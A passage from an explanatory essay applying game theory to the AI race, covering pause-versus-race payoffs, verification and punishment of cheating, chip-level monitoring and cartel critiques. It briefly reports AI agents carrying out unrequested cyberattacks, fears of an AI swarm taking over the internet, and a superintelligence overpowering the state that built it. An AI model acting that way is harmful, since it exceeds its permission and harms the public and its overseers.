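The evidence for the 15 per cent figure is weaker than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes. Those answers concern the danger from advanced AI in general, not the extra danger a state creates by racing instead of pausing. The figure also determines how much speed a state gains by taking the risk. If racing carried a 30 per cent risk, equal states would pause together at a C of 0.29, but neither would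 pause against a racing rival until C reached 3.06.

Two of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Their affiliation matters less for the paper's mathematics, which anyone can check, than for its claim that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Part of the evidence for that claim is an open letter the institute published in 2023, which called for a six-month pause and was signed by more than 30,000 people. The paper also cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and a 2023 declaration on AI risks signed by 28 countries. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't measure C, which depends on how a government ranks catastrophe against losing to its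 rival.

### Why winning might not save the winner

Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that a state would still have to overcome three dangers to benefit from winning the race.

One danger is war. A rival would have most reason to bomb the leader's data centres if the leader's AI system could disable the rival's nuclear deterrent. The leader could try to hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to conceal. The rival could keep pace by stealing the technology if the project's security was poor, but good security would give it more reason to attack.

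Another danger is losing control of the system. If it could overpower the world's armies, it could also overpower the state that built it. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.

The remaining danger is that whoever controlled the system could take over the winning country. This is a strong objection to racing in the name of democracy, but it matters less to self-interested leaders who expect to hold that power themselves.

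Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a stag hunt because of these dangers. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but only this arrangement fits their description.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. That threshold is far below the 69 per cent needed in the opening section's stag hunt, because here mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone.

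They also give an example in which a state races despite knowing the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. If the United States puts survival first, it will build the system. It would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese system to below 10 per cent, or if building its own carried more than about an 11 per cent chance of provoking a ruinous war. Fear of a common disaster is therefore not enough to restrain a state that fears its rival more.

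### Losses that a company doesn't count

A company can lose at most its future profits, while a disaster could cost the public far more. In the earlier example with a hazard of 3 per cent, racing is worth $20 per dollar of current annual profit and pacing is worth $16.67, so two selfish firms race. If a disaster also imposes a fixed loss on the public, the expected present cost of that loss is 0.03/(0.10 + 0.03), or about 23 per cent, of its full amount. Racing therefore does more harm than good once the public loss exceeds about 14.4 times the firms' combined annual profits, or about $720 billion for two firms that together earn $50 billion a year.

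This calculation leaves out what the public gains from faster progress, such as earlier cures for diseases. If those gains were large and the possible disaster were small, selfish companies might develop AI too slowly. But for a disaster that could kill a large share of humanity, companies that consider only profit would start pacing far too late.

Some disasters might not threaten the companies. A purely selfish developer would ignore $300 billion of damage done by its AI system if it could keep operating without paying for it. Laws that make developers pay would bring their interests closer to the public's, although no company could pay in full for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

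### Different beliefs about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. If the firms disagree about it, the less worried one determines how fast both go. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 7 per cent a year and the other believes 2 per cent. The second firm thinks racing is worth more than pacing, so it goes at full speed. Once the firms are level, the cautious one can't make anyone safer by slowing down, so it races too.

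One company leader's public position changed considerably in 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism" and complained that some earlier voices had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

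Amodei's first reason could also make selfish restraint harder. If full speed rose by a fifth while safety advanced no faster, pacing would mean giving up more growth. For a constant hazard, the cutoffs in the earlier example would rise from 4 and 6 per cent to 5.6 and 8.4 per cent. AI that speeds up its own development therefore leads to pacing only if the companies also come to believe that the hazard has risen more than the cutoffs have.

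Despite his concern, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't make safety advance faster. If they could, a company might prefer to spend more on safety rather than slow down.

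The other companies' endorsements of a slower pace are only weak evidence of what their leaders believe. They came days after a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A company gives up little by supporting a slowdown before anyone has to slow down, and it may hope that the rules will hold back its rivals more.

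Financial decisions can be more revealing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic would give up profits to avoid those risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". That could be a sacrifice, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

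The American government was less worried, at least in public. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, The Times of Israel reported, and later in September he promised not to "stifle" the technology. In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Yet his administration had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline suggests that both governments see some shared danger, but it requires little sacrifice and doesn't show how either ranks that danger against losing the race.

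Trump's refusal could mean that he thinks the danger is small, that he is confident of the American lead, or that he expects China to cheat. Companies' reasons for continuing to race are just as hard to infer. In the first example, at a hazard of 5 per cent, two firms might race because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer to pace.

A conditional offer could distinguish between these explanations. Each company would sign a binding speed limit that took effect only once all its close rivals had signed, with checks they all trusted. A company that privately put the effective hazard above the lower cutoff would have a selfish reason to sign, and one that put it below the cutoff would refuse. Governments could make the same kind of offer to each other. If China and the United States both trusted the checks and one still refused, distrust could not explain the refusal, which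 would leave two explanations: it considered the danger too small, or its chance of winning too good to give up.

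## Fifth answer: agreements last only where cheating is seen and punished

A conditional offer to slow down is useful only if each party can tell whether the others have kept their side. Arms-control specialists use the term "verification" for the means of checking this. According to the fifth answer, a party cheats when it expects to gain more before its rivals respond than it will lose afterwards.

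### How soon rivals must notice

Suppose two rivals have agreed on a limit, and each decides every month whether to keep it. Each gets R a month while both keep it, and P a month if both race. A rival that cheats while the other complies gets T a month until the other notices, which takes k months. From then on both race. Each month of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by δ, which is between 0 and 1.

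Keeping the agreement forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T for k months and P from then on, which is worth (T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k)/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what cheating adds each month, and the bottom is how much the cheater's monthly payoff drops once its rival responds. If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the fraction is 0.5. The agreement then holds if the rival notices the cheating within 13 months when δ is 0.95, or within 3 months when δ is 0.8.

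In the opening section's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 4 and 3, the limits fall to 7 months and 1 month because a cheater loses little when racing resumes.

Punishment may also be temporary, because after a breach both sides would do better to restore the agreement than to race forever. A cheater can anticipate this. If they return to the agreement after a year of racing, the 13 months in the first example fall to 7.

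In practice, the time inspectors take to find cheating varies. If they have the same chance of finding it every month, and both sides race for good once it is found, that chance must be at least (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)) to deter cheating. In the first example, the minimum is about 5 per cent a month when δ is 0.95 and 25 per cent when δ is 0.8, so fallible inspections can deter a patient party.

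### Why fast progress leaves less time

The value of δ depends on a party's impatience and the chance that the race will still be undecided next month. A company that discounts the future by 1 per cent a month and sees a 4 per cent monthly chance that someone wins the race has a δ of about 0.95. If that chance rises to 19 per cent, δ falls to about 0.8. Fast AI progress raises the chance because a decisive advance could come in any month.

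The pessimists point out that a cheater may also win before anyone responds. If it needs ten months to win and its rival takes twelve to notice, the threat of punishment won't deter it, however much it values the future.

Even if both sides obey a pause, the time a cheater would need to catch up can shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their systems but keep adding chips. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

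The shorter this window, the more monitoring the countries need, and neither will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the worked example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1 and a successful breakout is worth 3.2. With a 12-month window, a 32 per cent chance of catching the cheater in time is enough, because cheating is then worth about the same as restraint. The window falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause, and the necessary monitoring then costs more than the countries will pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start.

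Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The direction of the effect is more robust, provided computing power keeps growing. Agreement is also harder when the rivals are closely matched. In the example, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement.

Relying on deterrence has another weakness. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. That much monitoring is enough to discourage a country that calculates as the model assumes, but it offers poor protection against one that overrates its chances.

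### A long future makes bargaining harder

A high δ helps enforcement, but Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that expecting a long future together can also delay agreement. In his model, two states must first settle on one of two deals. Each prefers a different deal and can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. They face the problem of cheating only after settling, under a continuous-time version of the condition above.

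Suppose one deal gives the first state 0.6 a month and the second state 0.4, and another reverses the shares. Each state loses 0.5 a month without a deal and gets 1.5 a month while it cheats undetected.

| Discount rate | Longest delay in noticing that either deal can survive | Average wait for a deal if neither state gives in at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a month | 12 months | 2 months |
| 1% a month | 60 months | 11 months |

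More patient states can tolerate slower detection of cheating, but they also bargain longer over the terms, because whoever gets the better deal will benefit from it for longer. A permanent international body for AI could have both effects. Rapid AI progress would give states a reason to settle quickly, but it would make the deal harder to enforce.

Fearon also finds that lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. If the split were 0.8 and 0.2 at the higher discount rate, the limit would fall from 12 months to under 9. But a state that would suffer more without a deal will put up with worse terms, so the bargains in the second answer, which preserve the leader's advantage, hold best when the follower has poor alternatives.

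States that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to negotiate seriously. Even governments that take the danger of AI seriously might therefore not hold serious talks, because they doubt that compliance could be verified.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspection can expose cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it also often prevents agreement. In their model, one state might build weapons and another wants to check that it doesn't. Inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or to win an arms race. If even the least intrusive inspection that deters cheating reveals too much, no deal is possible.

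Suppose a state believes that inspections with more than a 15 per cent monthly chance of catching it cheating would expose its military secrets. In the earlier example, inspectors need only a 5 per cent chance when δ is 0.95, so a deal is possible. When δ is 0.8, they need a 25 per cent chance, and the state refuses. Faster progress lowers δ, so it can destroy an agreement by requiring inspections that the state will not accept.

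Without this conflict, Coe and Vaynman find that some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting cheating was. Their historical cases suggest that the conflict is common:

- Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Its government feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow it.
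- Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a broad arms treaty would have needed, because they might have exposed its weaknesses. The most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count.
- During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The evidence rests partly on what officials said at the time, and a government that wants more weapons can also cite security when it turns inspectors away. The warship limits are harder to reconcile with the view that security was just an excuse, since the same powers accepted limits where they could avoid inspections.

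AI looks closer to the cases that are hard to monitor. Coe and Vaynman expect limits on warships to be easier to monitor from outside than limits on cyber weapons, because warships are large and look unlike civilian goods. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to restrict the military uses without losing the civilian ones. A data centre might serve hospitals, a commercial chatbot and an army, and an inspector with full access could learn about all three.

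Engineers are trying to show inspectors only what they need to know. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on the cables into and out of a data centre. The devices would record digital fingerprints of all the traffic without revealing its content. An auditor could later demand the data behind a particular fingerprint, and a sealed facility would check it for violations. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. If it works, states could safely accept more monitoring.

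### Who would watch and who would punish

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies would mainly help by detecting cheating sooner. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists them among 28 possible ways to check limits on research. The study starts from a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research. The closest precedent is in nuclear power, where the American regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every plant in the country since 1978.

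Resident evaluators can notice changes that an annual audit would miss, but they can monitor only the organisations that admit them, and they can't punish anyone. Detecting secret projects requires other methods, such as rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

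*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor that would sit alongside each AI chip. The processor could reveal cheating by proving how the chip had been used, or prevent it by stopping the chip from doing forbidden work.

Their case for stability is that defecting would be worth less than keeping the agreement. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Let W be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Defection doesn't pay when W × (1 − d) × q is less than 1. If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, q has to be below 74 per cent. Quick detection would keep q near 50 per cent, because the cheater would have little time to build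 a lead.

The result is sensitive to these guesses. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on q falls from 74 to 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, and winning is still worth 1.5, the limit falls from 74 to 68 per cent. They also suggest a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning outside the agreement might still join. With W at 1.5, however, it would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 17 per cent, or if the other side offered it better terms.

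An agreement could use chips that only report violations or chips that block them. If the chips only report, each side keeps a large stock of computing power that it can turn to forbidden work as soon as the agreement fails, so a breach could lead to a sudden and dangerous race. Blocking avoids this as long as it works, but a state that found a way around the block could pull far ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

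The threat of sabotage is one way to punish cheating. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tried to gain sole control of advanced AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

Harsher punishment helps least when progress is fastest. Suppose that sabotage lowers a caught cheater's payoff in the first example from 1 to −1 a month. The longest delay in detection that still deters cheating rises from 13 months to 21 when δ is 0.95, but only from 3 months to 4 when δ is 0.8, which represents faster progress.

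The threat must also be believable. In Gan's model, a country that catches a cheater responds only if regaining its position is worth the added losses and risk. By the same logic, a state might hesitate to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's AI project if doing so risked a war worse than losing the race. The state would also have to find the project first, so sabotage can't replace verification.

A government can punish its own companies without starting a race, because it can fine a cheater and make it comply again while its competitors keep complying. With the same payoffs and δ at 0.95, the government would need a fine of about 34 to deter a company that could cheat for a year before being noticed. That is about 11 months of what the company earns by complying. With δ at 0.8, the fine would have to be about 136, or 45 months of those earnings. A company might go bankrupt before paying that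 much, so the government would also need the power to stop the work.

Some people in the industry have asked for such powers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory testing and legal authority to block dangerous releases. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). But an American law can't bind a Chinese developer, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A government that sees itself as competing in the AI race may not want to enforce limits on it.

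### Voluntary commitments with penalties

If governments won't impose limits, companies might agree to penalties themselves. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues studied this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). They used evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategies are earning the most.

In their race, a developer can take precautions at every step or skip them all. Skipping them is cheaper and makes the developer s times as fast, but brings a risk that it loses everything it has gained. If s is 2 and the race is short, there are three cases:

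| Risk from skipping precautions | What is best for developers as a group | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 50% to 83% | Take precautions | Skip precautions |
| Above 83% | Take precautions | Take precautions |

Only the middle case needs a remedy. An authority that punished all risk-taking could also stop fast development in the first case, where speed benefits the group. To avoid this mistake, it would need to know the risk in advance.

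Han and colleagues therefore let developers decide whether to promise to take precautions. The promise counts only if both parties make it, and only those who break it face a penalty, which slows them down. Developers willing to promise also skip precautions when their rival refuses, so the rival can't exploit them by refusing. The penalty can come from the other developer, which slows itself down somewhat by punishing, or from an outside institution. They find that commitments backed by these penalties lead to good outcomes for the group in all three cases, but that voluntary promises need some form of enforcement to be effective.

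The model counts only benefits to the developers. A disaster wipes out a risk-taker's gains but doesn't harm bystanders, so what is "best for the group" may be bad for the public. The model also assumes that a cheater stays in the race long enough for a penalty to slow it. That makes the model stronger evidence for penalties on everyday safety shortcuts than for a pact that one breach could end.

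### What would make a party defect

An agreement that holds at first can fail when circumstances change. In the first example, with δ at 0.95, rivals have 13 months to notice cheating. The models point to five changes that would shorten this time or make it insufficient:

- *A sudden lead.* A breakthrough makes cheating more profitable for the party that has it. If T rises from 5 to 8, rivals have to notice within 6 months.
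- *A last chance.* A laggard that expects the agreement to lock in its defeat gains less by keeping it. If R falls to 1.5 for that party, the limit is 2 months. Roussel and colleagues' Subversion case, where only the laggard races, has a similar cause.
- *Hidden progress.* The limit stays at 13 months, but a party that can work unseen for longer than that has reason to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face the same temptation when they deploy new systems only after a lag.
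- *Doubt about a rival.* Suppose a party sees a 10 per cent chance each month that its rival will abandon the agreement anyway. It then has less future cooperation to protect, and the limit falls to 4 months.
- *A new entrant.* A developer outside the agreement can take customers from its members and keep the danger high. If this lowers R to 2, the limit is 5 months.

A breakthrough by the leader may convince the laggard that it has one last chance. The leader may expect this and defect first. Parties could write responses to such changes into the agreement, including payments to a laggard, terms for admitting new members and regular reviews of how fast inspectors must work. In Gan's example, verified safety research by both countries during the pause extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months because it makes cooperation more valuable.

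### Whether verification is ready

Critics object that nobody can yet verify compliance with a serious limit on AI. Anthropic supports building the means for a slowdown, but its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, concedes much of this point. It says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues during a pause could inherit the lead. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement fits the fifth answer, but it requires nothing of Anthropic until someone can verify what the other developers are doing.

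In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) thinks Anthropic still understates the difficulty. He argues that a pause would be unenforceable without physical checks throughout the chip supply chain and that China is unlikely to take part.

The engineering evidence supports the critics on chip-based methods. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. No working prototype of a meter built into chips to count their computations meets the need. By one estimate, leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Chip manufacturing is also becoming less concentrated, which will make a common standard harder to impose. Ansari also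 finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to confirm the computing power that companies report.

Simpler tools are more developed. Cloud providers already record who uses their chips and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal large computing sites. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but it is unknown whether it would do as well against an operator determined to cheat.

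One reply to the critics is that verification doesn't have to be perfect. The earlier calculations show that a modest chance of detection can deter a patient party, and several imperfect methods together may provide that chance. Scher notes that small experiments are hard to detect because researchers can try many ideas with little computing power, but that they need far more computing power to learn whether an idea works at scale. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large computing sites and on the relatively few people able to advance the frontier, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands by his estimate.

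This advantage may not last, because AI systems may soon do most AI research. They are easy to copy and harder to find than human experts, though Scher points out that monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

Supporters also reply that the tools are immature partly because few people have worked on them. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers developing such technology as a small group. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration of their network device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes practising on a narrower problem, checking that exported chips stay where they should. Video inspections of data centres are already fairly well established, and the paper also suggests a newer method,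 asking buyers at short notice to return particular chips. These checks would detect violations but leave the punishment to governments.

Some historical evidence supports each side. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible even when relations are tense. But Anthropic observes that earlier verification systems, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build, and it doesn't expect there to be that much time for AI.

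If chip companies began work on built-in meters at the end of 2026, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to estimates that Ansari cites. Any agreement before then would have to rely on resident auditors, whistleblowers, electricity records and inspections of known data centres. Those methods suit limits on large, visible training runs better than limits on research ideas.

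## Which constraints they would choose

A rival that trusts the inspectors may still refuse to sign, because it will also consider what it would have to give up under a limit, whether the limit would change who wins the AI race, and whether it would prevent a harm that the rival itself would suffer.

### Ranking the constraints

These questions fit into one comparison. Suppose a constraint lowers the chance of a disaster by r, and a disaster would cost the party L. The constraint costs the party c directly, for example through delays, and lowers its chance of winning by d. If A is the winner's advantage, a self-interested party accepts the constraint when

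r × L > c + d × A.

Let L be 100 and A be 50. A testing rule that cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, costs 1 and leaves the race unchanged is worth accepting, because 2 is more than 1. A speed limit might cut the risk by 10 points and cost the leader 4. If it also lowers the leader's chance of winning by 5 points, the total cost is 6.5 and the leader accepts, but if it lowers that chance by 15 points, the total cost is 11.5 and the leader refuses. Poor verification can also lead to refusal. If secret cheating means that the speed limit cuts the risk by only 5 points, the leader refuses even when the total cost is 6.5.

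The table applies the same five questions to seven constraints, starting with the one selfish rivals seem most likely to accept. The ranking is an inference from the answers, not a study's finding, and it assumes the rivals know roughly who is ahead.

| Constraint | Cost to the leader | Does it change who wins? | Can rivals check it? | Does it prevent harm to the signatories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
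| 1. Bans on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons | Very low | No | Partly: testers can probe public systems but not secret military ones | Yes: an epidemic could reach any of them |
| 2. Incident reporting | Low: embarrassment and some lost secrets | No | Partly: a company can hide an incident inside its own network | Yes: it warns them of failures they might repeat |
| 3. Testing and audits | Moderate: staff time and later releases | Hardly, if all wait equally long | Fairly well, if the evaluators are independent | Yes: some accidents |
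| 4. Security standards | Moderate: expensive protection and slower research | It helps the leader, because laggards can steal less | Partly: inspections can expose weaknesses | Mostly for the leader, which has the most to lose from theft |
| 5. Speed limits on AI that improves AI | High | Possibly: the leader can't widen its lead as fast | Poorly: the work happens inside companies | Yes: loss of control |
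| 6. Caps on computing power | High: computing power is often the leader's main asset | Yes: they help rivals with more efficient methods | Fairly well at large sites | Yes, until better methods need less computing power |
| 7. A moratorium | Very high | Yes, if anyone cheats or stays out | Poorly for small experiments | Yes: potentially the most |

Developers and states would agree first to ban narrow uses of AI, because hardly anyone would give up profits by doing so. These bans may still be hard to uphold. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

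Testing looks more expensive to a company acting alone than to one whose rivals must test too. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), points out that companies recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competition pushes down their margins. If that period lasts 26 weeks, a company that alone waits two weeks for tests loses about 8 per cent of it. If every company waits two weeks, rival releases come later too and the period stays at 26 weeks, but an agreement would not delay developers outside it.

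American companies have a common interest in stronger security standards because they all lose if a foreign government steals their models. But a state that is behind and relies on copying would give up one of its best ways to catch up by agreeing to such standards.

Speed limits and computing caps could rank in either order. A leading developer or state may be more willing to agree to a speed limit, because it could keep its lead and its chips. But a cap is easier to enforce, because inspectors can find large data centres but can't easily see how much of a company's research its own AI systems are doing.

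Whether rivals would accept the constraints in the lower half of the table also depends most on which of the five answers is right. Behind a veil of uncertainty, where no rival knows who leads, each expects d to be about zero because one rival's loss of winning chances is another's gain. All of them would then accept the speed limit in the example, since 10 is more than 4. If they know who leads, the followers could win over the reluctant leader with a side payment of more than 1.5. The pessimists would expect agreement only on constraints that don't affect the race, mostly those in the first three rows. Greater shared danger raises r × L and makes the more demanding constraints worth accepting, but they last only if the rivals can check each other's compliance.

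### Amodei's ladder

In September 2026, Amodei ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries. According to Huamani and Chan, he thought the most feasible was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to reach. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be harder still.

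He ranked three constraints in the same order as the table. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* that, as recently as January, Amodei thought slowing AI was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

Amodei argued that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". Whether he is right depends on how one measures advantage. Suppose the leader's capability is 60 and its rival's is 50. If both grow by 20 per cent a month, they reach about 535 and 446 after a year. If both grow by 5 per cent a month, they reach about 108 and 90. The leader is 20 per cent ahead in either case, which supports Amodei. But the absolute gap is 89 in the fast race and 18 in the slow one, so a leader that needs a large absolute gap to dominate its rival would lose most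 of that gap by slowing down.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives a reason to take the second measure seriously. If one side automated AI research first, its lead might grow until it outmatched everyone else militarily. According to the same paper, China would probably remain a great power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. A speed limit that both sides kept might therefore appeal more to China than to an American government hoping for dominance.

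The calculation also assumes that both sides slow down. If only the leader slows to 5 per cent a month, its rival overtakes it in about six weeks.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with its deterrent. A country that can already destroy any attacker with 1,000 missiles loses little by giving up its 2,000th. Nobody has identified a level of AI capability that would be enough in the same way. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. It proposes other models, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

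### Rules that protect profits

A cartel is normally a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell so that they can earn more. On a rival account of AI safety, selfish companies want a cartel, so they agree readily, but on rules that protect their profits.

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A company can gain from a rule that is expensive for everyone if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose an established AI company earns 500 a year and a small rival earns 40. A compulsory audit costs each of them 50. The small company closes, and its customers bring the established one an extra 80. The established company now earns 530, so it has reason to support the audit even if the audit never finds a danger.

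Such a rule is easier to pass if people with better motives want it too. The economist Bruce Yandle called this "bootleggers and Baptists", also in 1983. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the ban. In AI, researchers worried about disaster make the moral case and leading companies profit, though one person can do both.

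Schneier (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, observes that leading AI companies' models lose value within months and that open-source and Chinese developers, only a few months behind, give similar models away. Slower progress at the frontier could help with the first problem by keeping each model valuable for longer. Suppose a model costs 10 to train and earns 3 a month until its successor replaces it. With a new model every six months, the company makes 18 − 10 = 8 per model, or about 1.3 a month. With a new model every twelve months, it makes 36 − 10 = 26, or about 2.2 a month. The slowdown raises monthly profit by more than 60 per cent, even if it makes nobody safer.

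This works only if customers keep paying for the older model. If a free competitor catches up after six months, the extra earnings disappear, so the leading companies would want the limit to cover their competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, two equal companies earn more when both advance, so they would choose a joint slowdown only if they feared disaster. How to interpret the companies' enthusiasm for pacing depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

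Several critics made versions of the profit argument in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Horowitz has his own interest here, since his firm invests in AI start-ups. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

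In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares, and it had already adopted the kinds of testing that Amodei wanted the government to require of others. Karpf objects more specifically to the evaluators who would work inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job there.

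Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that they are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He thinks voluntary evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Companies may agree to audits easily because they expect to influence the auditors, which weakens the third row of the table.

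### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March and still chaired his council on science and technology, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need the government's help to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks wrote that the companies could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. He objected to what they wanted in return. He wrote that they should stop asking for a suspension of competition law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products.

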